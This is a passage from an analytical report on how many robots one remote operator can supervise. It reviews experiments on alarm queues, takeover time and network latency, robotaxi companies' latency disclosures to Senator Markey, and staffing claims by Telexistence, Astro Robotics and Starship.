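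Operators can also fixate on one robot while others need help. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent this with a timer. Their 48 participants worked in pairs with 24 robots. After an operator had spent 30 seconds on one robot, the software either suggested moving on, or gave a warning and switched the operator to another robot five seconds later. Neither version changed the number of victims found or missed.

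The 30-second timer may have been too crude. Gao and colleagues set it using an earlier study in which people took about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot, so it would have interrupted many operators working at a normal pace. It also applied whether or not another robot needed them. A prompt that appeared only when a more urgent robot was waiting might work better, but this experiment did not test one.

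Supervisors can also perform poorly when they have too little to do. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. An operator who spends all night watching robots that are working normally has a similar task.

Recent eye-tracking results suggest that the robots most in need of help may also be the least interesting to watch. Zhou and colleagues showed 12 novices eight minutes of video of two household robots, with three camera views of each. For each kind of activity, they compared its share of the gaze shifts from one robot to the other with its share of the time. Precise arm and hand movements attracted more looks than expected, while driving and standing idle attracted fewer. One participant got bored when a robot became stuck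 and looked back once it seemed to have found a new object.

That finding is a problem for continuous monitoring, because a delivery robot in trouble often stands still. The evidence is thin, however, because the participants watched recordings and could not help either robot. They also had to talk to the robots throughout, to keep them engaged, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this may have affected where they looked. Still, the finding supports having the robot or the software raise an alarm instead of relying on an operator to notice the problem.

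### Choosing which robot comes next

*Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes two experiments on whether software should decide the order in which a person answers robots' alarms. In the first, 30 people each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, one had a panel listing every failed robot, and one showed only the oldest unresolved alarm. Every fault was equally difficult, so the researchers expected the full list and the single alarm to work equally well.

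The number of victims found was about the same in all three sessions. But failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds for attention with the full list, 1,120 with single alarms and 1,210 with no alarms. Only the difference between the full list and no alarms was statistically significant. People with the full list were also quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view, although victims never triggered alarms. Showing one alarm at a time seems to have removed some benefit of the full list that had little to do with faults.

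In the second experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots with faults that took different times to fix. This time one version of the panel showed the quickest fault first, which in queueing theory is the order that clears the most jobs in a given time. The number of victims found again did not differ between versions. People missed 15 victims with the full list, 13 with the quickest fault first and 11 with the oldest first, but the oldest-first panel also led to the most false marks.

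In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded from this second experiment that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because the quickest-first panel was never the worst on any measure. Lewis and colleagues later called the results of directed attention "poorer than predicted" and suggested that people may switch tasks more efficiently when they choose to do so themselves. The data fit either interpretation, but they do not show that automatic ordering lets an operator handle more robots, since each experiment used a single team size.

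A quickest-first rule would also be dangerous for a service fleet. A robot stuck halfway across a road might take four minutes to free, while one confused by a bin beside a wall might take 20 seconds. An operator following the rule would help the robot in the road last. A useful ranking has to include the harm done by waiting as well as the time each job takes.

Later systems learned the ranking from data. A model by Swamy and colleagues, which imitates an operator's own choices, helped people with a simulated navigation task in a study with 12 participants. Fleet-DAgger, a 2022 method from Ryan Hoque and colleagues, could give help first to robots that were uncertain or had broken a constraint, and it trained the whole fleet on the corrections. Its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the comparison methods. In the simulations with 100 robots, however, trained programs replaced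 the human supervisors, and these programs do not get tired or lose track. The physical test used four robot arms and two people.

By 2026 researchers were giving AI models more of this work, such as flagging robots for rescue in the *HELP* set-up. Zhou and colleagues use language models to group the reasons operators give for shifting their gaze. The models also suggest reasons for other shifts, and the operator can correct these suggestions. Zhou and colleagues want designers to use the results to make robots on routine errands less distracting. The method helps explain an operator's attention, but it does not sort help requests as they arrive.

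A language model that sorted the requests could read each robot's message, look at its camera image and move a robot in the road to the top of the queue. It could also put an urgent request near the bottom. If the operator saw only the top request, nobody would notice the mistake until the queue had cleared. The first alarm experiment suggests showing the operator the whole ranked list and letting them overrule the order. Researchers would then have to test whether tired operators actually overrule it.

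### What experience changes

Most of these studies used beginners, but staff in a control centre soon gain experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, compared 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and five experienced operators. Each person watched the same recordings of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels and could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to go to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much this had helped.

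Novices stepped in earlier than the others, and on average their help made no significant difference to how much ground the robot covered. More experienced people gave the robot longer to free itself, and their help increased the area it covered. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices were still about as confident as experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, while the intermediate group rated themselves 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants gave no ratings.

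Each person supervised only one robot, so the study cannot show how many robots an expert could handle. The results do suggest why a new operator might handle fewer. Every unnecessary intervention takes time from the other robots, and a robot given a badly placed point may soon need help again. On-request support, which most participants preferred, would prevent some unnecessary interventions but would not improve how well operators place points.

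The differences between groups are also less certain than the reported significance levels imply, because the analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent observations even though each of the 27 participants supplied four. With only five experts, one unusually good or bad expert could change the result.

### From a 15-minute session to an eight-hour shift

The sessions in these experiments lasted between 8 and 40 minutes, so they reveal little about how an operator performs seven hours into a night shift. They can show which of two screens works better for a fresh operator, or that the full rescue task becomes too much for one person somewhere between 8 and 12 robots.

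It is unclear whether short sessions overestimate or underestimate what staff can do. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the pairs' performance depended on the order of their three sessions, and the researchers dropped the first session from one analysis because people were still learning. Employees with months of practice would probably be faster. But paid volunteers in a 15-minute test have a clear goal, are constantly active and know it will soon end. Real operators get tired, take breaks and hand over to colleagues, and they may go a long time without a serious problem.

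The experiments are also too small to measure rare mistakes. The two alarm experiments produced about 315 robot-hours of supervision, which the hypothetical fleet of 80 working robots in the first section would reach in about four hours. If an operator overlooks a dangerous situation once in every 10,000 robot-hours, that mistake will most likely not occur in an experiment of this size. The researchers got measurable results by planting faults and victims along every path. This is a sensible way to compare screens, but participants who expect a fault at any moment may watch more carefully than operators who haven't seen one all week.

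These limits help to explain why the studies don't agree on a ratio, but better experiments would not produce a universal one. Four talking robots, eight robots that need directions and 100 drones flying a shared tactic place very different demands on an operator. Even with the same robots and task, the best ratio depends on what the company counts. When software took over the navigation, the pairs found more victims but also missed more. A manager who counted only victims found would conclude that each person could supervise more robots, while one who counted misses might want to assign fewer.

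## Experiments and measurements on takeover and delay

An operator who answers a help request has to understand an unfamiliar scene from delayed images, then send instructions that also take time to arrive. Researchers have measured the transmission delay much more precisely than the time people need to understand the scene, although understanding usually takes far longer.

### Joining a robot in the middle of its task

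Situation awareness includes a sense of what will happen next, and people base much of that on what they have just watched. Someone walking behind a delivery robot may see a child run behind a parked van, but an operator who opens the robot's view a moment later sees only the van.

In *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, Varga and Haidegger divide the operator's mental work into perceiving the scene, comprehending it, projecting what will happen, deciding, and acting. A narrow camera view makes the scene harder to perceive. A screen crowded with separate feeds can make it harder to comprehend, even if the feeds show all the necessary information. They warn that extra cameras can increase the mental load unless designers integrate them carefully.

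Mutzenich and colleagues argued in 2021 that theories of situation awareness need updating for remote operators, who do not feel the vehicle move and may switch between vehicles in different places. In a 2022 study of remote driving experts, Tener and Lanir described similar difficulties, including missing physical sensations and a restricted view. Both papers are mainly about what remote operators lack, while most timed experiments test drivers inside the car, who take over when its automation reaches its limits.

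*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews takeover experiments. Mean takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across studies but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in individual studies. People generally reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly after a mentally demanding task.

Remote operators probably need longer than drivers in the seat, who can look around and feel how the car is moving. Takeover time also usually ends when the driver acts, whether or not they have understood the situation. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes an experiment by Walch and colleagues in which people watching a video had four to six seconds' warning before their car reached fog. The length of the warning made no significant difference, which suggests that they reacted at once without assessing the scene.

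In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness switched modes and redirected their eyes faster. Takeover time and other more deliberate responses depended more on spare capacity, the attention left over from other tasks. An operator who is also watching seven other robots has less spare capacity.

The robot-team experiments are closer to the work of a control centre, but their averages of 19 and 31 seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim include searching the picture and using the map, so they don't show how long understanding alone takes. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, early help from novices achieved little on average, which gives some indication of what happens when people act too soon.

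A company could use its own recordings to measure operators' understanding and early mistakes. It would show an operator a stopped robot's view, blank the screen after 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and ask what the robot should do. The share of wrong answers after each viewing time would show how much more often operators are wrong when they decide early.

Even a few extra seconds per request matter for staffing. In the earlier example of 100 robots and five operators, if operators took 12 seconds longer to understand the scene, the average wait would rise from 24 seconds to about 43.

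In the process described in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator typically takes over from a standstill. If the robot has stopped somewhere safe, the operator usually has more time to look around than a driver taking over in a moving car.

### Giving control back

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* lists three ways to start the handback after teleoperation: the operator requests it, the vehicle offers it, or the system transfers control automatically. The operator then watches the vehicle drive itself for a while before disconnecting. These steps come from expert interviews, so they describe how a handback should go and do not include an error rate.

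An operator might steer a delivery robot around roadworks, click "resume" and move on to the next request. If the command gets lost, the robot keeps waiting for steering while the operator believes it is driving itself. It may wait a long time without sending a new help request. Conversely, the robot may detect a clear path and set off while the operator is still steering, so the two issue conflicting commands. Human-factors researchers call this kind of misunderstanding mode confusion.

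Even when nothing fails, latency means the operator briefly cannot know who has control. On a link that takes 150 milliseconds each way, the robot's confirmation appears at least 300 milliseconds after the operator clicks. A cautious design would keep the robot still until it has accepted control and the operator's screen has shown the confirmation. This might add a second to each case, a short delay compared with leaving a robot standing unnoticed for half an hour.

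The robot must also be somewhere its software can work before the operator can hand back control. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes a car that can drive itself only on motorways and meets a blocked stretch. A remote driver has to leave at the next exit, follow a detour and rejoin the motorway before the automation can resume. A delivery robot might similarly need an operator to steer it back to a mapped pavement. A company should count the whole detour, plus any time the operator spends watching after the handback, as handling time.

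### Where the delay comes from

The delay starts at the camera, which at 20 frames a second may capture an event up to 50 milliseconds after it happens. The robot then compresses the video, the network carries it, and the operator's computer decompresses and displays it. After the operator reacts, the command travels back, and the motors take time to respond. Engineers call the time from the camera lens to the operator's screen "glass-to-glass" latency, which excludes the return journey.

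The network may add less delay than people expect. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a German remote-driving system with a glass-to-glass latency of 150 to 200 milliseconds, where using 4G instead of a wired connection added a median of only 36 milliseconds. Driving tests in American cities measured an average 4G latency of about 82 milliseconds, but another source they cite reports latencies of up to 358 milliseconds in the United States.

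Mechanical delay can be even longer. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the delay between a steering command and the vehicle's response reached 750 milliseconds. The delay depended largely on the vehicle's control system and steering mechanism, which a faster network would not improve. According to the paper, this system is safe only below 20 km/h.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) measures the video and command links separately in a driving simulator. In the fastest setting, video took a median of 62 milliseconds and commands about 8 to 10. The tests raised the video delay to as much as 287 milliseconds and the command delay to 108. A fixed automatic controller did the driving, which removed differences between people, but the results don't show how a person would adapt to the delay.

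For someone steering continuously, the total delay probably matters more than how it is split between the two directions. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Luck and colleagues with remotely controlled ground vehicles. People took longer to finish when the delay was longer, but it made no difference whether the delay was on the way to the vehicle or on the way back.

### What the 300-millisecond study tested

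Discussions of remote driving often cite a delay of 300 milliseconds as dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on robotaxi companies' remote staff, gives this figure and cites a 2019 experiment. Neumeier carried out that experiment with five colleagues and reprints the study in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023).

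Twenty-eight licensed drivers with no training in remote driving used a simulator with three monitors. The experiment added a round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds, split equally between the two directions, to the simulator's own delay of about 66 milliseconds. The courses were a slalom between pylons, a gently curving road and a parking space, with no other traffic.

| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
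|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Curving-road speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Parking speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Overall workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

With the 300-millisecond round trip, drivers slowed down in the slalom and steered more sharply, but their lane-keeping was not significantly worse. With 600 milliseconds, they wandered more within the lane on both courses and left it more often in the slalom. Neither delay had a significant effect on parking.

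The figure of 300 milliseconds is ambiguous because it is the round trip in the middle condition, where the effects were modest, and the one-way delay in the worst condition, where driving clearly deteriorated. Neumeier and colleagues suggested that trained operators might cope with round-trip delays below 300 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey does not say which delay it means, but sets the figure beside companies' one-way delays. A company that reports a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds is already at Neumeier's 300-millisecond round trip, but a reader might think it had reached only half the limit.

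The experiment also cannot establish what length of delay is dangerous. It included no other road users and tested only three delays, too few to show at what length driving began to get worse. The drivers were beginners and could slow down at will.

Neumeier and colleagues also tested a delay that changed along the route. Their experiment did not confirm earlier findings that people cope better with a constant delay, possibly because the changing delay was tested on a different road. Nine of the 28 participants misjudged the longest constant delay, complaining that it was unpredictable.

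### Later driving tests

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive remotely in a simulator with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay. The set-up already took 413 milliseconds to show the result of a turn of the steering wheel on screen, so even the condition with the least delay had more than Neumeier's middle condition. The longer delay made people correct their steering more often but had no significant effect on their average speed.

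The crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100. There were so few crashes that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69, a reduction, to 7.55, a large increase. A company could not use this result to show that the extra delay is safe.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues emphasise that delay increased heart rate, but their table lists both a higher heart rate and a longer interval between beats. A faster heart has shorter intervals, so these results are hard to rely on. The results on picture quality are more useful. With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the sharper of two compressed pictures, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition. The coarser picture did not pass the same test.

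Delay can affect even slow robots. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) tested lane changes at 1.2 metres a second (4.3 km/h) with a latency of 500 milliseconds. On a sloping road and without steering assistance, a wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the lane border, though this figure comes from only three trials. A robot that strays that far on a narrow pavement could drop a wheel off the kerb.

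Parking in Neumeier's simulator was about equally slow, but delay had no measurable effect there. The sloping surface, the manoeuvre or the accuracy it required may explain the difference. A delivery company should therefore test its robots on the tightest and steepest parts of their routes, because low speed alone may not leave enough room for error.

Varga and Haidegger argue that people's situation awareness and skill now limit teleoperation more than networks do. They list delays up to 500 milliseconds as acceptable for care robots, which help people in homes or hospitals. In their own trial, five people guided a surgical research robot with a round-trip delay below 20 milliseconds, and performance still varied strongly with experience. The trial shows that skill matters on a good connection, but they did not test a bad one or report scores.

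For remote driving, their table also gives target delays of less than 100 milliseconds for video and less than 20 milliseconds for commands. Most of the delays that robotaxi companies reported to Senator Markey are longer than these targets.

### What the companies reported

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. The figures below are one-way and come from their replies and later correspondence.

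| Company | Usual latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

These numbers may not measure the same thing. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, while Nuro refers to "total delay" in its letter. A company that leaves out the delay added by video compression or the screen will report a lower figure even if its operators experience the same delay. A median also doesn't show how late the slowest messages arrive, and May Mobility's worst-case delay is about four times its usual one.

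Waymo and the office of Senator Edward J. Markey disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, because its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's own latency figure is two-thirds higher for its overseas centres, which are in the Philippines. Both can be right, because light in a fibre-optic cable takes roughly 60 milliseconds to cover the 12,000 kilometres between Manila and Phoenix. Distance could therefore explain more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds for the overseas centres, but it matters much less within the United States.

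The next table extends the earlier half-metre example to longer delays and to a car. It shows how far a remotely steered vehicle travels between a hazard appearing and a correction reaching it, assuming the operator reacts instantly and the delay is the same in both directions. The last row instead uses the average takeover time for drivers inside the car.

| Delay | Delivery robot at 6 km/h | Car at 50 km/h |
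|---|---|---|
| 300 ms (150 each way) | 0.5 m | 4.2 m |
| 500 ms (250 each way) | 0.8 m | 6.9 m |
| 1 second (500 each way) | 1.7 m | 13.9 m |
| 2.72 seconds (average in-car takeover) | 4.5 m | 38 m |

Half a metre is enough for a robot to hit someone's ankle, but the car covers more than eight times that distance. Results from remote cars therefore overstate the danger of latency for pavement robots in open space. A robot should still stop before an operator takes over because, as the last row shows, a moving robot would travel much farther during the operator's reaction time than during the link delay.

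### Advice that arrives late

The companies reply that latency matters much less when the vehicle keeps control. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers their requests. Zoox claims in its letter that its cars would ignore stale advice if it "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo describes in its letter a car that waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

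The argument is sound for steering, because a robot that receives a path can follow it using its own sensors, with no further delay from the link. An extra 100 milliseconds then hardly matters on a request that takes 20 seconds.

But advice also goes out of date while the operator thinks. Suppose an operator looks at a gap beside a van, spends ten seconds deciding and tells the robot to go through. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second could have covered 14 metres, compared with 0.2 metres during a one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds, so a faster network would do little to keep this advice up to date.

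If a pedestrian has moved into the gap by the time the operator's answer arrives, the robot can probably detect the person and wait. It is harder for the robot to check an answer that depends on interpreting the scene. For example, it might ask whether a police officer's gesture means "go", and the officer might change the signal before the answer arrives. A robot that needed help with the first gesture may not be able to read the second reliably. The robot has the same difficulty checking advice that was wrong from the start, as when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

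The company's promise is therefore strongest for physical obstacles and weakest for rules, gestures and intentions. A useful test would replay old requests, add obstacles or change signals after the operator has answered, and count how often the robot still follows the advice. It should cover both kinds of change, because a robot could do well with obstacles and still fail with signals.

Giving each operator's answer an expiry time would help with both. May Mobility told Markey that its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. A company could let "the gap is clear" expire after a few seconds and "that object is an empty bag" last longer. Once an answer expired, the robot would have to request a new one, which is safer but adds to the operators' work.

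### Ways to reduce the harm

Speed caps are the simplest remedy for delay during steering. Tesla told Markey that its operators can take direct control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. The company also checks the connection and starts direct control only from a standstill. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but the company had never used it outside training.

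Neumeier describes a method that adjusts the speed to the measured delay, taking account of braking distance, curves and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The braking part follows from a standard formula:

stopping distance = speed × (reaction time + delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If an operator reacts in one second and a delivery robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, a robot travelling at 6 km/h with no delay stops in 3.1 metres. With a round-trip delay of half a second, it would have to travel only 1 km/h slower, at 5 km/h, to stop in the same distance. Slowing down does not restore steering accuracy, however, and the wheel in the neural-network test crossed the border at an even lower speed.

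Path suggestions avoid remote steering, but they work only if the robot can follow the path and detect hazards along it. An operator may still have to steer if a sensor has failed or the robot wrongly reports that an object is in the way.

A predictive display helps an operator steer by marking where the robot should be when a new command arrives, based on its speed and recent commands. The operator can then steer from that position instead of the old one in the video. The prediction will be wrong if a wheel slips, and the display does not show where a pedestrian has moved. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) proposes a related method in which a predicted path guides the vehicle, and describes a plan to test it with nine drivers on a simulator.

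Software can also correct the vehicle's motion directly. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, a learned speed controller reduced the largest speed error outdoors from 0.6 to 0.4 metres a second, at a target speed of 1 metre a second and a latency of 300 milliseconds. The error was still 40% of the target speed, so a robot using this controller would need extra space around it.

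Earlier warnings give operators more time to understand the situation before they take over. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that drivers preferred a system that explained the problem 30 seconds ahead and asked them to take over 15 seconds ahead. A robot that detects roadworks down the street could likewise send its request before it reaches them. However, some early requests will prove unnecessary and still take up operators' time.

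If the link fails during teleoperation, the robot has to notice and stop by itself. Most of the companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey described some version of this, and Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without help. The objection is serious for a remotely steered delivery robot that loses its link halfway across a road. It may have needed an operator because its own software could not manage the crossing.

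The company also has to decide how long the robot should wait for a fresh command before stopping. With a limit of half a second, the robot in the braking example would travel 0.8 metres before it began to brake and another 1.4 metres before it stopped. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops on a link whose delay occasionally reaches half a second, and each could leave the robot standing in the road. The robot should therefore check the connection before it leaves the kerb, and wait there if the link is too unsteady to last the crossing.

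## What companies report about their service robots

A shelf-stocking robot in the back room of a shop faces few of these dangers. If its link fails, it stops, and the usual result is a half-empty row of drinks. This makes it easier for one operator to supervise many robots. The Japanese company Telexistence has one of the better-documented fleets of this kind.

### Three hundred shops and one office in Manila

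Telexistence's robot arm stands behind a convenience store's refrigerated shelves and refills them with bottles and cans. Software normally plans its movements. Telexistence says that when an attempt fails, an operator takes control over the internet and finishes the job. A typical case is a bottle that has rolled over inside the shelf. Genki Sano, the company's chief technology officer, claims in Microsoft's *Telexistence Deploys AI and Remote-Controlled Robots in 300 Convenience Stores, Utilizing Azure* (2025) that operators can complete any restocking task the software fails. Microsoft supplies Telexistence's cloud computing, and its article includes no record of tasks attempted and finished.

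The operators work for Astro Robotics, a startup in the Philippines whose office the magazine Rest of World described in October 2025. According to the passage reprinted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, around 60 young people monitor robots in over 300 stores, day and night, and one of them puts on a virtual-reality headset when a robot drops a can. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* reports from the same article that the robots need help about 4% of the time and that each operator manages up to 50 of them at once.

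The headcount suggests fewer than 50 robots per operator. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat occupied all week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Sixty people can therefore fill about 14 seats. With one robot in each of 300 stores, that makes about 21 robots per operator on duty. Forty hours is a reasonable guess, since BruntWork's *Robot Controllers*, a job advertisement for similar work in Manila, offers four ten-hour shifts a week.

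The estimate of fourteen seats is probably too high, because it is based on all 60 people being operators, with nobody on leave or in training. The number of robots is also uncertain. Telexistence announced a plan in 2022 to put the robots in 300 stores, and in March 2025 Microsoft still wrote that the company was introducing them in about 300. Astro Robotics' *Robot Operator*, an undated job advertisement, mentions only "over 100 stores".

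| Robots | Operators | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 employed | 5 |
| 300 | 14 on duty | 21 |
| 300 | 12 on duty, if a sixth of the staff are away | 25 |
| 100 | 14 on duty | 7 |
| Not stated | One, at most | 50 |

The highest figure could still be true at times. Six operators with 50 robots each would cover all 300, leaving the other eight free for training, breaks or other work. "Up to 50" may also be the software's limit, or the load on a quiet night. It seems unlikely that Rest of World's description means 60 people in the room at once. That would mean only five robots each and about 250 employees, and the company had just over thirty employees in December 2023, when Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) quoted its president as saying it was still in a pilot phase.

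### Four per cent of what?

The 4% could be a share of time or a share of attempts. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* treats it as a share of time, reporting that the machines work alone 96% of the time. If the robots ran all day, 12 of the 300 would need an operator at any moment. Fourteen operators would be busy about 86% of the time, above the 70% at which performance dropped in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. An operator with 50 robots would have, on average, two needing help at once, more than one person could keep up with. On this reading, the 4% and the 50 robots per operator can both be true only if the robots stand idle for much of the day.

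When Telexistence announced robots for 300 stores, it estimated that each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day and shelves up to 1,000 bottles and cans.

If instead 4% of those items went wrong, each robot would need up to 40 rescues a day, and the fleet would need 500 an hour. If each rescue took one minute, about eight operators would be busy at any time, so a team of 14 could manage comfortably. Six operators with 50 robots each would have to finish every rescue in 43 seconds without a pause. The announcement describes remote help as being for "rare cases", which is hard to reconcile with 40 rescues a day.

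A journalist who visits the office can count the people in it, but would need the log of help requests to check the failure rate, along with the number of attempts and how many minutes each rescue took.

Some features of the job make a ratio of 20 or more plausible. A dropped can does not need immediate attention. Shelves look much the same from shop to shop, so an operator needs less time to understand the scene than on an unfamiliar street. Telexistence also claimed that video reached the operator within 50 milliseconds, including the network delay. That would be much faster than the German remote-driving system, which takes 150 to 200 milliseconds. Light in a fibre takes about 15 milliseconds to cover the 3,000 kilometres between Tokyo and Manila, which would leave little time for the camera, compression and display. The company made the claim in 2022, when its own employees did the remote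 work, and did not say where they were located.

### What the operators earn

Outsource Accelerator reports that the operators earn roughly $250 to $315 a month, about the same as call-centre agents. This agrees with *VR Operator*, a job advertisement in which Astro Robotics offered 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month for work in an office in Makati, Metro Manila. The company asked for experience in call centres and technical support, and told applicants they would pass hardware and software faults to a repair team.

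Holistic News compares this pay with a Japanese minimum wage of nearly $2,400 a month, but that figure is much too high. At the national average minimum of 1,121 yen an hour set in 2025, a full-time worker earns about 194,000 yen a month, or roughly $1,300, which is still more than four times as much.

Holistic News also argues that a Japanese worker can be in only one shop while a Filipino operator looks after 50. The advantage is smaller when measured in working hours. Sixty people working 40 hours a week at the control centre supply about 343 hours a day, or 1.1 hours for each of the 300 shops. Each robot replaces one to three hours of shop work a day, so at the low end the control centre uses more human time than the shops save.

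Astro's operators cost about $50 to $63 per shop per month, but would cost about $260 at the Japanese minimum wage. One hour a day of shop work at that wage costs about $230 a month. If the robot replaces only that hour, the whole saving would come from moving the work to a lower-wage country, and the company would still have to cover the cost of the robot. If it replaces three hours a day, its work would be worth nearly $700 a month, which could cover the operators' wages even in Japan. This calculation combines figures from different years and assumes that the operators do nothing else, but it shows why a company might build a control centre abroad before its robots need much less help.

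Astro's founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, also cites labour supply as a reason. Japan is short of shelf stockers and has been cautious about immigration. The arrangement also creates new risks. Manila Bulletin mentions internet connectivity as a challenge for Astro, and one failed connection in Manila could cut off every shop. Operators can also feel sick in a headset when the picture lags behind their movements. If they need frequent breaks, fewer than 14 operators may be ready to help even when 14 seats are occupied.

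### Selling the corrections

Operators' rescues are also recorded as demonstrations of how to fix a mistake. Telexistence supplies these recordings to Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains AI models for robots. In its announcement of the partnership, Telexistence describes a loop in which the robots work in shops, the models train on the new data, and the improved models go back into the robots. The aim is to use the recordings to automate the recoveries that operators now perform.

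Telexistence planned to start selling this kind of data in January 2026 as robot-motion datasets, priced by length in hours and task complexity. AWS credits operators' demonstrations with making the models work in the company's newer shop-counter robots. Philippine recruiters now advertise for people with the same skill. TalentTech Solutions asks its *Robot Operator* staff to record unusual cases and failures for AI training, and KMC Solutions prefers *AI Robot Operator* candidates who have played video games professionally.

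Training will probably reduce the number of requests for help faster than it reduces the operators' work. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a robot needs 40 rescues a day, 30 easy ones that take half a minute each and 10 hard ones that take two and a half minutes each. An operator spends 40 minutes a day on that robot. If the software learns to handle all the easy cases, requests fall by three-quarters, but the operator still spends 25 minutes a day because the average rescue now takes two and a half minutes instead of one. A company that gave each operator four times as many robots because requests had fallen by three-quarters would overload its operators.

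Data collection also makes staff numbers harder to interpret. An operator who is repeating a task to collect training data counts as staff but can't help a robot in trouble. Without knowing how many of Astro's 60 staff do this, an outsider cannot tell whether 21 robots per seat is too high or too low. There is also no fixed date after which a company stops needing data collection or remote help, because new tasks bring new failures. For example, Telexistence (2025) and Seven-Eleven Japan plan to put a humanoid robot into shops in 2029 to do a much wider range of jobs than refilling a fridge.

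### Starship's hundred robots per operator

Starship Technologies set a much higher target for its pavement robots. In July 2016 it estimated that one employee would eventually operate 100 of them at a time (Fortune, 2016). The robots had by then covered only 5,000 miles in tests. Two years later the company had about 100 operators, and its robots managed only half of their road crossings on their own.

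Starship Technologies (2025) reported a fleet of more than 2,700 robots in November 2025 and aimed for over 12,000 by 2027. By April 2026, the fleet had passed 3,000. The investment research firm Sacra says the fleet runs autonomously over 99% of the time, with remote operators helping when necessary.

If exactly 1% of the robots' time needs an operator and all 3,000 are working, 30 operators are busy at once, or one for every 100 robots. Starship predicted that ratio in 2016, but it leaves the operators no spare time. At 70% utilisation, the company would need 43 operators on duty, or one for every 70 robots. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* thought that Starship had about seven robots per person, which would mean more than 400 operators on duty. Only a count of operators on duty could show which ratio is right, because the fleet size is compatible with any of them.

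Starship's other totals are a better guide to how often trouble could arise. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies lays claim to ten million autonomous deliveries* reports 22 million kilometres of travel and about 200 million road crossings. The average delivery thus involves 2.2 kilometres and 20 crossings, including the robot's trips between jobs. If a robot handled 99% of crossings alone and the failures were independent, it would still need help on 18% of deliveries.

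The same article describes the crossings as "Level 4" operation without active human supervision. SAE International defines Level 4 as automation that can reach a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong, within the conditions it was designed for. A Level 4 vehicle may still receive advice from a remote operator, so the label does not imply that Starship has few operators. The totals come from Starship, and outsiders would need the company's logs to check them.

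Starship Technologies has strong reasons to want fewer remote supervisors. It hopes to expand in grocery delivery, where it argued in a 2026 statement that demand "can only be met with high autonomy levels". In 2016 it wanted to cut the cost of a London delivery from as much as £12 to £1. In April 2026 it said it saved $3 to $4 compared with a human courier, and it still described roughly $1 per delivery as a long-term target.

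### Other pavement robots

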